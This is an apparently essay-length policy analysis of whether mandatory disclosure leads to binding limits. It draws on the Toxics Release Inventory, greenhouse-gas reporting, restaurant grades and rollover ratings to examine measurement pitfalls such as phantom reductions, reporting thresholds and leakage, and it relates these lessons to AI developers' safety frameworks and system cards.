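# Does disclosure lead to binding limits? Evidence from pollution, climate and minerals reporting, and what it implies for AI safety disclosure

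## What disclosure-first sequencing means and how it can be tested

Governments often require companies to publish facts about the harm their products or operations may cause. Food makers print fat and sugar content on the packet, listed companies report their debts, and factories report the toxic chemicals they release. In the United States the practice goes back at least to 1906, when Congress made food sellers list ingredients, and it has spread quickly since the mid-1980s. The European Union and several American states have begun to apply it to developers of the most capable AI models.

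People who campaign for disclosure laws usually expect companies to behave better once outsiders can see what they do, or expect legislators to go on to pass binding rules. Disclosure-first sequencing means seeking disclosure first, in the expectation that it will make binding limits easier to win later. Congress passed the Securities Act in 1933 to make companies reveal their finances to investors. Felix Frankfurter, who advised President Roosevelt on the bill, called it a "modest first installment of legislative controls", as Fung, Graham and Weil recount in *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2002). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has described much the same plan for AI. In 2025, according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, he argued that a national transparency standard would help Congress understand the technology and decide whether to do more. A year later,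 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the time had come for "more serious and binding regulation".

A disclosure demand requires a company to publish information but does not otherwise restrict its conduct. A substantive constraint is a rule or enforceable commitment that restricts what the company may do. For example, Congress banned leaded petrol when it could have required a label on the pump and left the choice to drivers. According to *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil's 2007 study of eighteen disclosure policies, it did so because lead can damage children's nervous systems and legislators would not accept that some communities should stay more exposed than others. In AI, a duty to publish the results of safety tests is a disclosure demand. Anthropic's proposal *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which accompanied Amodei's essay, calls for a substantive constraint by giving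 the government legal authority to block or deter the deployment of a dangerous model.

### Two links and three outcomes

The strategy depends on two causal links. The performance link is that disclosure changes the conduct or harm being disclosed, for example by lowering emissions. The rules link is that disclosure leads to a substantive constraint. Either link can fail while the other holds. Companies may clean up without any law following, or they may carry on as before until legislators act on the published record.

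The links also affect each other, but not always in the same direction. In 2000, after Firestone tyre failures and rollovers of Ford Explorers had killed people across the United States, Congress avoided the dispute over how to mandate safer designs and ordered the government to give every model a star rating for rollover risk. In 2001, thirty models earned one or two stars and only one earned four. By 2005, one model earned two stars, none earned fewer, and twenty-four earned four. Carmakers had also begun fitting stability-control equipment voluntarily, which Fung and colleagues credit with ending a generation of lobbying against a safety standard. Congress told regulators to write one in 2005. Better performance made a rule easier to pass in this case, but it may have made rules less likely in the chemical industry, where Fung and colleagues report that companies cut their toxic releases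 partly to avoid stricter pollution rules.

The rules link has three possible outcomes. In escalation, which campaigners hope for, a binding limit follows disclosure, as happened with the rollover ratings. In a stop at reporting, the duty to publish stays in force but no limit follows. For example, a 1988 federal law requires large American employers to give sixty days' notice of plant closures and mass layoffs, but Congress has never gone on to restrict the closures themselves. In displacement, which is worse for campaigners, the disclosure rule makes a stronger measure less likely.

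It is hard to tell whether a reporting law displaced a limit or the process merely stopped at reporting, because in both cases the observer sees a reporting law and no limit. Telling them apart requires knowing what would have happened without the reporting law, which nobody observes. A judgment can also come too early. In 2003, a critic could fairly have said that star ratings had replaced a rollover standard, but by 2005 that claim would have been wrong.

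### Targeted transparency and the action cycle

Fung and colleagues call this kind of law targeted transparency. It requires companies or other organisations to publish standardised, comparable facts about specific products or practices for a defined public purpose. In their 2002 paper, they add that the reports name the company and appear at regular intervals. A cigarette warning falls outside the definition because it gives an instruction instead of facts. A sustainability report also falls outside it if the company chooses what to include.

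Such a law works less directly than an ordinary standard, which specifies what the company must do. Disclosure sends what Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) describe in a second paper, *The Political Economy of Transparency*, as an ambiguous signal, and the company decides how to respond. Whether anything improves then depends on a chain of reactions that they call the action cycle.

Their best example is restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County. Since 1998, restaurants there have had to display a letter grade from A to C that summarises their latest health inspection. People see the grade at the door when they are already deciding where to eat, so reading it takes no extra time, and some walk past a C. The manager notices the lost custom, guesses the reason and cleans the kitchen, because a better grade brings in money. Researchers found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and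 fell at those with a C, that hygiene improved, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness.

For any disclosure law, one can ask who reads the data, what decision they use it for, and why the publisher should care about that decision. Fung and colleagues say the information must become "embedded" twice, first in readers' routines and then in the company's. Readers use it when it tells them something they value, reaches them when and where they make the choice, and makes sense to them. Companies respond when readers' choices affect profit, reputation or some other company goal, and when managers can work out what caused the change.

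The cycle can break at any of these points. American employers must post data sheets on hazardous chemicals at work, but one study found workers understood only about 60 percent of the contents. Many workers also cannot easily change jobs or persuade a manager to change chemicals. Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery by hospital and surgeon. Only 12 percent of patients surveyed there had known of the reports before their operation, and fewer than 1 percent both knew the correct rating of their surgeon or hospital and said it had much influenced their choice.

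Even a completed cycle may not achieve the law's purpose. If shoppers read a nutrition label and switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, the label has changed what they buy without reducing heart disease. Fung and colleagues therefore distinguish having effects from being effective, and count a change as effective only if it advances the purpose of the law.

Disclosure can also influence companies without being widely read, because specialists can read it on behalf of everyone else. Few mortgage applicants look up a bank's lending record by race and income, but community groups and bank regulators do, and a bank that wants approval for a merger has to take notice. Companies may also act before any reader reacts, to protect their reputation.

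*Full Disclosure* lists six conditions under which disclosure suits a problem. A lack of information must contribute substantially to the harm, people must agree on how to measure improvement, and communicating the result must be practical. Readers must be able to act on the information, and companies must be able to improve. Uneven results must also be tolerable, because some companies will respond and others will not. Leaded petrol failed this last condition, and presumably any danger that a single careless company could impose on everyone would too.

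### What makes a disclosure system last

Disclosure laws tend to pass soon after a scandal, and attention then moves on. The costs fall on a few companies that know exactly what they stand to lose, while the benefits are divided among millions of people who each gain too little to have much reason to organise. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure*, takes this argument from the political scientist James Q. Wilson and predicts that most disclosure systems will decay.

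Some disclosure systems still improve: they cover more of the problem, become more accurate and are used more. The chapter traces this to two sources of support, organised groups of users and companies that gain from disclosing. Corporate financial reporting has both, because pension funds and other large investors press for better accounts and companies with credible accounts raise capital more cheaply. Campaign-finance reporting has many organised users but few politicians who gain from it, so it improves after scandals and weakens between them. Reporting of trade-union finances, which Congress required in 1959, had neither source of support and barely changed for four decades. Until 2000, a union member who wanted the figures had to visit a government office or pay by the page for copies.

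"Lasting", in this sense, refers to the quality of the reporting. A disclosure system can grow broader and more accurate for seventy years and still count as stopping at reporting if it never leads to a limit on conduct.

### Why campaigns begin with disclosure

Disclosure is easy to agree to because a company keeps its product and its freedom to decide what to change, and the legislature need not know where the right limit lies. Amodei says Anthropic took its earlier position because, in 2023 and 2024, nobody could say exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Publication is also easy to verify, in the narrow sense that anyone can check whether a document appeared by the due date. Disclosure is also hard to oppose, as Fung and colleagues suggest when they ask, "Who could oppose providing more information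 to the public?"

Their own cases show that disclosure can also meet strong opposition and cost more than expected. When the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, proposed in 1999 that hospitals disclose serious medical errors, doctors' and hospitals' associations fought public, hospital-by-hospital reporting, and the plan for national action collapsed. Regulators first estimated that the accounting disclosures that followed the Enron scandal would cost an average company an extra $90,000, but later estimates were many times higher. The advantages of starting with disclosure seem to shrink as the disclosure becomes more revealing. A campaign may quickly win a less revealing version that gives readers little to act on.

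### The cases

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database, in 1986, after a chemical accident in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American factories must report their releases of listed chemicals to it each year. The reporting duty does not limit those releases, so the database is a long-running test of what publication can do by itself.

CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, is a non-profit that asks companies, on behalf of investors, to answer a yearly questionnaire about their greenhouse-gas emissions and climate plans. CDP's request is not legally binding, so it does not meet the strict definition of targeted transparency, but this makes it a test of shareholder pressure.

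The conflict-minerals provision of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires companies listed in the United States to report whether certain minerals in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups had profited from mining. These companies are many steps removed from the mines, so the provision is a test of disclosure by companies that have little direct control over the harm.

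A safety framework is an AI developer's published account of how it will assess and manage severe risks from its models. It sets capability thresholds, commits the developer to testing whether a model has crossed one, and states what happens if it has. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that twelve developers published a framework after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. California now requires large developers to publish one.

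Developers publish a system card with a particular AI model to report the model's capabilities, the tests they ran and the safeguards they applied, whereas their framework states what they intend to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only three of twelve developers committed to continuing public disclosure of their risk assessments.

Even if a framework contains a promise to withhold a model, it is a disclosure rather than a constraint unless someone outside the company can enforce that promise.

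### Telling an effect from a coincidence

If emissions fall by 30 percent in the years after a reporting law, the cause could be a recession, cheaper equipment or another regulation. Companies may also have changed how they estimate emissions. The effects of disclosure laws are especially hard to isolate because these laws often follow a scandal, which also puts pressure on companies. The carmakers that improved their designs after 2000 faced new star ratings, but also lawsuits, Senate hearings and frightened customers.

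Difference-in-differences deals with part of this problem. It compares the change over time in a group subject to the rule with the change in a similar group that is not. Take an invented example, with equal numbers of factories in each group:

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories that must report (average tonnes) | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Exempt factories (average tonnes) | 80 | 60 | −20 |

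The exempt factories cut 20 tonnes without any duty to report, so the estimated effect of the law is only 10 of the 30 tonnes cut by the factories that had to report (−30 − (−20) = −10).

The answer rests on the assumption that, without the law, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers make this more credible by checking that the groups moved in parallel for several years beforehand, but they must still choose whether to expect equal falls in tonnes or in percentages. If they expect equal percentage falls, the reporting factories would have dropped by a quarter to 75 tonnes without the law, and the effect shrinks to 5 tonnes. Leakage, which means moving a harmful activity to where nobody has to report it, can distort the result more. If every reporting factory had shifted 5 tonnes of emissions to an exempt one, the table could look the same even though the law had reduced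 nothing, because without the shift the figures would be 75 and 55 tonnes, a fall of 25 in each group.

An event study tests something narrower, whether investors thought the news mattered. The researcher measures how a company's share price moved around an announcement and subtracts the move expected from the market that day. If the share falls 3 percent when the market's movement would have predicted a fall of 1 percent, the abnormal return is −2 percent, or a loss of $200 million for a company worth $10 billion. This can show that investors saw the data and that the company had a reason to respond, but not that it did respond. The method works only if the news was a surprise and nothing else important happened to the company at the same time.

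Both methods can test the performance link. The rules link is harder to test, because a national legislature passes a given law once, and there is seldom a comparable legislature without the disclosure. Researchers have to examine the history of each law to see whether its drafters relied on the published data and whether companies that had already improved stopped resisting. To test for displacement, they have to check whether a stronger proposal was under serious discussion and lost support once the reporting law had passed. The fact that a limit followed disclosure is weak evidence that disclosure led to it, since a legislature can impose a limit without an earlier reporting stage, as Congress did with leaded petrol.

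## How published emissions figures put pressure on factories

The Toxics Release Inventory was a late addition to the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which Congress passed after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, mainly to help American towns prepare for chemical accidents. Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, recount how a few senators and their staff added a requirement that manufacturers publish their routine releases of toxic chemicals, most of which were intentional and legal. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal regulator, and most environmental groups took little interest. Publishing figures seemed a weak tool compared with pollution limits backed by penalties.

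The duty applies to each factory separately. Under the original rules, a factory had to file if it employed at least ten full-time workers and, in a year, made or processed more than 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of a listed chemical, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. For each chemical, the factory reports how many pounds it released into air, water, land or underground wells, and how many it sent elsewhere for disposal. The form records a chemical's weight but not its danger, so a pound of a carcinogen counts the same as a pound of something much milder. Companies may estimate the amounts instead of measuring them.

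Factories file their forms by 1 July for the previous calendar year. EPA checks them, puts the data online and later publishes a national analysis. The first figures, for 1987, came out in June 1989, and the wait is still long. EPA released the full 2023 data in October 2024 and its analysis in August 2025.

### How far releases have fallen

Researchers usually use 1988 as the baseline because the 1987 reports were unreliable. In 1988, more than 22,000 facilities reported releasing nearly 5 billion pounds, according to *Expansion of the Toxics Release Inventory Program*, an EPA history. For 2023, EPA counted 3.3 billion pounds from 21,669 facilities. That is about a third less, but the totals are not directly comparable because EPA added 286 chemicals to the list in 1995 and seven industries, including metal mining and electricity generation, in 1998. Land disposal, largely by metal mines,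 now makes up about two-thirds of the total.

Comparisons over shorter periods are safer. EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis* reports a 54 percent fall over 25 years, starting after mines and power stations had joined the inventory. For the earlier period, Graham and Miller follow only the industries and chemicals that were in the inventory throughout, and find a 46 percent fall between 1988 and 1999. The two percentages cover different groups of polluters, so they cannot be combined into one figure for the whole period.

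Releases fell by 37 percent in the five years to 1993, but by only 10 percent in the next five. EPA officials told Graham and Miller that factories had made the cheap changes first and that a booming economy had made further cuts harder.

The national total also depends heavily on a few sites. In 1999, 50 of almost 21,000 manufacturing facilities accounted for 31 percent of releases. Three paper mills accounted for 40 percent of the fall in discharges to surface water since 1988. One had closed, one was running below capacity because demand was weak, and one had installed pollution controls under a legal settlement with the EPA. These cuts could have happened without publication. Between 1988 and 1999, releases fell by 56 percent in chemicals and 8 percent in primary metals but rose by 62 percent in food and drink, even though all three industries had the same reporting duty.

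### Investors

An investor might infer from heavy releases that a company faces clean-up costs or lawsuits, or that it wastes materials. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, tested whether the first publication of the figures, in June 1989, gave investors new information, and found that shares in the reporting companies fell by more than the market's movement would predict. Konar and Cohen (1997) also found significant abnormal returns, again for the whole group of listed companies that reported.

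A 1998 study by Khanna and colleagues examined whether chemical companies responded to the market's reaction. According to a summary in Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (2005), investors reacted to repeated reports, which let them compare a company with its own past. Companies whose shares had suffered then cut releases at their own sites. Both these companies and those whose shares had gained sent more waste elsewhere, so some of the response may have moved waste without reducing it.

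Linda Bui, an economist at Brandeis University, found a flaw in the early share-price studies. The usual calculation assumes that the unexplained movements of different shares are independent, but movements on the same day seldom are, and EPA publishes every company's figures on the same day. Suppose the shares of 50 companies fall by an average of 0.7 percent more than expected, and each share typically strays from its expected return by 2 percent. If the movements are independent, the standard error of the average is 2/√50, or 0.28 percent, and the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. If each pair of shares has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard error is 2 × √(1/50 + 49/50 × 0.1), or about 0.69 percent, and the fall could easily be due to chance.

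Bui repeated the test on the owners of petroleum refineries. With the old method, their shares showed an abnormal return of about −0.7 percent on the first announcement day, with a standard error of 0.3 percent. Bui then treated the companies as a single portfolio, which avoids the false assumption, and compared them with petroleum companies that did not report to the inventory. The reporting companies had significant abnormal returns on four of the 50 trading days studied around the yearly announcements, two positive and two negative. The non-reporting companies also had four such days, and chance alone would produce two or three.

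This seriously weakens the earlier findings, which rested on the same assumption, but does not refute them for every industry. Oil shares move with the oil price, and one announcement fell on the day the oil exporters' cartel OPEC announced a price rise, so a small reaction could easily have gone undetected. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) compared three highly polluting industries and found that the market's reaction varied by industry.

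### Residents and local officials

People who live near a factory have the most obvious reason to care about its releases. If they learned something new from the published figures, house prices might reflect it. In 2002, Bui and Mayer compared repeat sales of the same homes in Massachusetts and reported that published release figures had no significant effect on prices at the postal-district level.

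The industries that had to start reporting in 1998 gave researchers another chance to study the effects of disclosure. Their figures became public in 2000, as Moulton, Sanders and Wentland explain. Neighbours of a power station presumably knew that it polluted, but now they could see how much. Sanders found that households revised their view of local pollution when the new data appeared.

Even so, a fall in house prices hurts homeowners, not the factory, and Bui points out that it might even benefit the factory. Residents need some other way to press the company, and they may have more influence over a plant that hasn't been built yet. Research using confidential Census Bureau records on factory openings is consistent with this. In counties that the inventory showed to be among the dirtiest in the country, fewer polluting plants opened afterwards, and the number of clean plants opening rose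 by more than the number of polluting ones fell. The shift was strongest in rich counties and was reversed in poor ones. Publication may therefore have changed where polluting plants opened as well as how many did, and we cannot tell from the county comparison alone what happened to the national total.

The balance of power between a factory and its neighbours also seems to matter for existing plants. In The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory*, Michael Toffel and Glen Dowell summarise a study they did with Anil Doshi. They used an expansion of the list of reportable chemicals as a natural experiment, tracking how different kinds of factory responded when they had to reveal releases they had never published. Large plants had worse pollution trends than small ones where there were few other establishments nearby, but size made no difference where there were many. The researchers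 attribute this to a dominant local company's ability to resist pressure.

They also found that privately held plants improved more than plants owned by listed companies. This counts against the idea that disclosure works mainly through the stock market, since a privately held company has no publicly traded shares to lose value. Because every plant in the comparison had to disclose, the study can show which plants responded better, but not how much disclosure reduced releases overall.

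### The press and the managers

Hamilton, who studied journalists as well as investors, found that journalists were more likely to cover companies with higher emissions figures. Each year's data also led to national and local lists of the "top polluters". According to Graham and Miller, executives who decided to act wanted above all to be off the next list. They therefore favored better maintenance, different cleaning procedures and simple chemical substitutions over slower, costlier changes to the product or process. Because the lists ranked companies by the weight of their emissions, executives had no particular reason to start with the most dangerous chemicals.

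Publicity grew stronger when the data became easier to use. In 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website where people could enter their postal code, rank local polluters and send a ready-written message to a company's president. Ranking polluters had previously taken reporters or campaigners months. Almost immediately, the president of the chemical manufacturers' association warned its members that they would have to cut emissions further. The warning is good evidence that the industry expected publicity to hurt, but it does not show how much companies cut as a result.

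Some companies may have responded before any outsider did, because the law made their executives add up releases from all their factories and sign the total, often for the first time. The totals were much higher than expected. In 1985 the congressman Henry Waxman had estimated that American industry put 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and industry representatives denounced the figure as paranoia. The first reports totaled 2.7 billion pounds, more than thirty times as much.

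If managers hadn't known how much material they were losing, the new figures might have shown them ways to cut waste that paid for themselves. Bui's study of refineries partly supports this. Between 1987 and 1992 the refineries used more of three major groups of toxic inputs, yet their releases of those chemicals fell by between 1.7 and 22 percent, so they were wasting less. But refineries with lower releases tended to be slightly less productive. Bui estimates that a large improvement (one standard deviation) went with a fall in productivity of about 1.2 percent. That suggests the clean-up had a small net cost, in which case managers probably had some other reason to undertake it.

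Doshi, Dowell and Toffel also found that plants close to their headquarters, or to other plants of the same company, improved more than isolated ones. They suggest that such plants can get expert help more easily, and that a company with several factories in one area has more of a reputation to protect there.

### Rules on other pollutants

Conventional regulation could instead explain the whole decline. American law already limited common air pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, and Congress tightened many of the rules in 1990, just as the inventory was getting started. Equipment or process changes that reduce those pollutants can also reduce toxic releases. If such changes caused the decline, the reported figures would have fallen even if nobody had published them.

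Bui chose to study refineries because the other easy explanations for a fall in reported releases hardly apply to them. Crude oil makes up more than 90 percent of their inputs, which leaves little room to replace listed chemicals with unlisted ones, and their output was rising. Yet their toxic releases to air fell by about 40 percent between 1988 and 1995.

To separate the effect of regulation from that of disclosure, Bui compared refineries that had the same federal duty to publish but faced different local rules. Counties that fail national air-quality standards for the common pollutants must regulate factories much more strictly, and toxic releases do not affect which counties fail. The federal reporting duty therefore cannot by itself explain a difference between refineries in the two kinds of county. After allowing for how dirty each refinery was at the start, Bui found that those in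 the strictly regulated counties released 2.62 pounds less per barrel of daily capacity than those elsewhere, when the average was 8.7 pounds. Refineries that spent more on running their controls for common air pollutants also had lower toxic air releases.

This is persuasive evidence that air regulation reduced toxic releases. But only 1.24 pounds of the 2.62-pound difference came from releases to air, so those refineries may have differed from the others in more than the air rules they faced. We also cannot infer from a difference between two groups of refineries how much of the fall over time the rules caused, let alone that disclosure caused the rest.

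Bui also compared states, about 35 of which had passed right-to-know laws that went further than the federal one by 2004. Refineries were no cleaner in states that only added reporting duties or offered technical help than in states that added nothing. In states that set a numerical goal for cutting total toxic releases, refineries released 10 to 14 pounds less per barrel of daily capacity after the goal was in place. I would not put much weight on the exact size of that estimate, because it is larger than the average refinery's entire releases.

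Refineries in these states had also started out much dirtier, at 53.4 pounds compared with 31.5 in states that relied on the federal law alone, so they had more to cut. Bui concludes that disclosure probably worked mainly through state and local officials, who saw the figures and took firmer steps of their own.

### Beyond refineries

Bui and Helgeson (2007), in *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment*, asked the same question about makers of printed circuit boards, which hold the components in electronic devices. Unlike oil refining, this industry consists mostly of small companies, and by 2003 cheaper Asian producers had overtaken the American ones. The industry's reported releases fell by more than 96 percent between 1988 and 2003, partly because the dirtiest plants closed. Bui and Helgeson could not tell whether the reporting duty or the market had closed them.

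Conventional rules mattered here too. Bui and Helgeson estimate that releases in the counties with strict air regulation would have been 125 to 245 percent higher without it. But strict local rules cannot explain why plants in the other counties, which had started out much dirtier, cut their air releases by more and had caught up by 2003. In water, releases of chemicals covered by the Clean Water Act fell by essentially 100 percent, which the study takes as strong evidence that the act worked, yet releases of chemicals it did not cover fell by 97 percent. Shared treatment equipment or the publication of emissions figures might explain the drop in uncovered chemicals.

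The circuit-board study also offers some evidence that companies acted out of fear of future rules. Releases fell further in states with numerical goals, even though most of those states had no penalty for missing them. Bui and Helgeson infer that companies expected binding limits if they ignored the goals. The inference is reasonable, but they draw it from the pattern of releases, not from evidence of what managers thought.

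### Why nobody can put a number on it

Researchers cannot estimate the inventory's total effect with difference-in-differences, because they lack data on releases from before reporting became mandatory and from similar factories that were exempt. Nobody tracked toxic releases before 1987, and exempt factories still do not report theirs. Researchers can compare factories that all disclose, as Bui and Doshi's team did, but those comparisons cannot show what would have happened if none of them had disclosed.

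The inventory's effect could in principle be larger than the 46 percent fall, because American manufacturing output grew by 48 percent between 1991 and 1999 and releases might have risen without the inventory. The effect could also be far smaller, given the new air rules, the plant closures and the few large sites that drive the totals. EPA's *Trends in Releases* lists production rates, raw materials, waste practices and control technology among the things that can change the figures.

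It is also unclear which cuts to count as effects of publication. If a state sets a reduction goal because its officials have read the inventory, the resulting cuts come from both publication and government pressure. Bui and Helgeson credit disclosure, "either directly or indirectly", with a significant fraction of the fall in circuit-board releases, but do not say how large that fraction is.

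## Why reported improvement can exceed real improvement

The toxic releases that factories reported fell 46 percent between 1988 and 1999, but the harm may have fallen by less. A factory can lower its reported total by changing how it estimates its releases, or by shrinking until it no longer has to report. Its owner can move work to an exempt site, or cut the chemicals that are cheapest to cut and keep releasing the dangerous ones.

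### Changed estimates

Because the inventory accepts estimates, a factory's reported releases can fall when only the method has changed. In *Environmental Regulation vs. Environmental Information*, a study of Canada's similar inventory, Harrison and Antweiler (1999) explain why this may matter more than deliberate lying. Managers who want their factory to look clean have a reason to understate its releases from the first year, and a constant understatement produces no false decline. But managers who replace a rough engineering estimate with a measurement may find that they had been reporting too much, and the correction then looks like a clean-up. Environmental groups call such cases "phantom reductions". New methods can also raise figures. Graham and Miller report that the paper industry's trade association adopted new estimates for 1994 that raised some mills' reported methanol emissions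 tenfold.

Researchers can check these reports against measurements of the air. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with concentrations at EPA monitors and found that large reported drops did not always come with similar drops in measured concentrations. A mismatch does not prove that a plant misreported, because monitors also pick up chemicals from traffic and small businesses, which don't report to the inventory.

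Their other test uses only first digits. In many datasets with values ranging from very small to very large, the share of numbers starting with the digit *d* is close to log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), a pattern known as Benford's law. About 30 percent start with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. De Marchi and Hamilton expected a chemical's reported emissions to follow the law if its monitored concentrations showed a similar decline from low first digits to high ones. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not follow it, which suggests that plants gave inaccurate figures for these two heavily regulated chemicals. The test cannot show whether the figures were too low, and heavily rounded figures might also fail it.

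Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that lead reporting became more accurate after EPA changed its rules in 2001. This makes the later data more useful but the trend harder to interpret, because part of any change around that year may come from better reporting rather than from changes in emissions.

In 1998 Natan and Miller published a telephone survey of factories, *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?*, which later writers cite for seemingly opposite conclusions. Harrison and Antweiler say the survey found that more than half of the reported reductions in production-related waste were only on paper. Currie and Schmieder (2008), in *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*, say it traced over 90 percent of the reductions in releases to changes in operations and production.

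The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Production-related waste includes chemicals that a factory recycles or treats, and most of it never reaches the environment. A factory can reduce its reported total by relabelling "on-site recycling" as "in-process recovery", which it doesn't have to report. Releases, such as solvent that escapes through a chimney, are harder to relabel. The survey therefore supports the reported fall in releases much better than the reported fall in waste, although it relied on what the factories told the interviewers.

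Currie and Schmieder also compared reported air releases in large American counties with birth records, which do not come from the factories. When reported releases in a county fell, pregnancies lasted longer, babies were heavier at birth, and fewer infants died. The link was stronger for chemicals known to harm development than for other toxic chemicals, and stronger for leaks near the ground than for smokestack emissions, which travel further. They calculate that the reported cuts in three chemicals could account for about 3.9 percent of the fall in infant mortality over the period. This pattern would be hard to explain if the cuts were mostly fictional. But it would also appear if every plant overstated its cuts by the same proportion, so it does not confirm the size of the cuts.

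### Plants that stop reporting

The inventory's thresholds apply to the amount of a chemical a factory makes or uses, not the amount it releases. Suppose a factory uses 10,500 pounds of a cleaning solvent, just over the 10,000-pound threshold, and releases 2,000 pounds of it. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases the same share. Its releases have fallen by about 114 pounds, but it no longer has to file, so the public total falls by 2,000.

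Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated the effect of reporting thresholds in Massachusetts, which runs its own reporting programme with thresholds similar to the national ones. Up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in toxic releases there may have come from plants that no longer had to report. This is an upper estimate for one state, so it would be wrong to subtract it from the national figure. Thresholds also distort comparisons between plants. When Bennear sorted plants into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest, ignoring the thresholds put a plant in the wrong group up to 45 percent of the time. Neighbours or reporters who rely on such a ranking could easily put pressure on the wrong plant.

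Governments sometimes change the reporting threshold themselves. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), EPA issued a rule in December 2006 that let more factories file a short certificate instead of the detailed form. Factories filed 12,365 certificates for 2006, 13 percent more than the year before. The Center for Effective Government's *EPA Releases 2006 TRI Data* raised the concern that part of that year's reported reduction came from the new rule.

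### Emissions that move

In 2010 the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program made it possible for companies to lower their reported emissions by shifting them to their own sites that did not have to report. The program required any facility emitting at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year to report its emissions to EPA, which published the figures online, but it set no limit on emissions.

A hypothetical company has one power plant above the threshold and one below it. The larger plant emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and the smaller, less efficient one emits 1.2 tonnes. After the programme starts, the company moves 8,000 megawatt-hours of production from the larger plant to the smaller one.

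| | Electricity before (MWh) | Electricity after (MWh) | CO₂ before (tonnes) | CO₂ after (tonnes) | Change in CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting plant | 100,000 | 92,000 | 100,000 | 92,000 | −8% |
| Exempt plant | 10,000 | 18,000 | 12,000 | 21,600 | +80% |
| Whole company | 110,000 | 110,000 | 112,000 | 113,600 | +1.4% |

The company's reported emissions have fallen by 8 percent even though its total emissions have risen by 1.4 percent. The company doesn't have to report the increase at its smaller plant because that plant still emits less than the reporting threshold of 25,000 tonnes.

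Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) looked for leakage among power plants in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*. The Department of Energy had collected emissions data from plants of all sizes since before 2010, so the study had earlier figures and a comparison group of exempt plants, both of which researchers on toxic releases lack. These data were already public but hard to find and use, so the study tests the effect of making information more visible.

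A difference-in-differences study of data from 2004 to 2018 found that reporting plants cut their emission rate, the carbon dioxide emitted per megawatt-hour, by about 7 percent relative to exempt plants. The cut was about 10 percent at plants owned by listed companies and 14 percent at plants owned by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants*, Muller (2024) suggests shareholder pressure as one reason. In their work on toxic releases, however, Toffel and Dowell found that privately held plants improved more.

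However, Yang and colleagues found no significant change when they averaged the rate over all the plants a company owned. In companies with both reporting and exempt plants, the reporting plants became cleaner but the exempt ones became dirtier. Rates at these exempt plants rose by 25 to 56 percent, depending on the statistical model, compared with exempt plants whose owners had nothing to report. Yang and colleagues infer that the companies expected disclosure to harm them, since otherwise they would have had no reason to shift emissions to plants that didn't have to report them.

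The 7 percent cut is better established than the leakage. When Yang and colleagues drop the suspect exempt plants from the comparison, they still find a 6.4 percent cut. Cheap natural gas, rather than disclosure, could still explain the cut, because reporting plants that burned coal or oil were especially likely to switch fuel. Yang and colleagues argue that gas prices give a plant just above the threshold no more reason to switch than one just below it. But they compared plants of all sizes, and large coal plants may have had more to gain from cheap gas.

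The leakage estimate is based on less data. The smaller figure, 25 percent, is only weakly significant, and few companies in the sample had no reporting plants. The study also measures rates rather than tonnes, so it would not detect a shift like the one in the invented example, where neither plant's rate changes. The increase it did find must involve something else, such as dirtier fuel or less efficient operation at the exempt plants.

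Emissions from exempt plants also could not have risen enough to offset much of the cut in tonnes. A plant with the sample's average output and emission rate emits roughly 1.2 million tonnes a year, and 7 percent of that is about 86,000 tonnes, more than three times what an exempt plant may emit in total. Owners probably let their exempt plants get dirtier, but this is unlikely to have cancelled the whole improvement.

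Companies could also shift emissions to their suppliers. Tan, Luo and Su's multi-country study, *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions*, reports that mandatory disclosure reduced emissions in companies' supply chains as well as their own, which is evidence against such a shift.

### Pounds and health risk

A figure can be accurate and complete but still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a factory releases 1,000 pounds of a mild solvent and 10 pounds of a chemical that is 1,000 times as toxic per pound. It then switches to a process that releases half as much solvent but 15 pounds of the toxic chemical. Total releases fall 49 percent, from 1,010 pounds to 515. Weighted by toxicity, they rise 41 percent, from the equivalent of 11,000 pounds of solvent to 15,500.

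Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp (2009), in *Information Disclosure Policy*, tested whether this gap matters in practice by comparing what American states did with the inventory's data. Where states published only the raw figures, factories released fewer pounds of pollution, but the risk to health barely changed. Health risk fell more in states that processed the data to make them more useful to the public. Factories seem to have focused on reducing the figures that the public could see.

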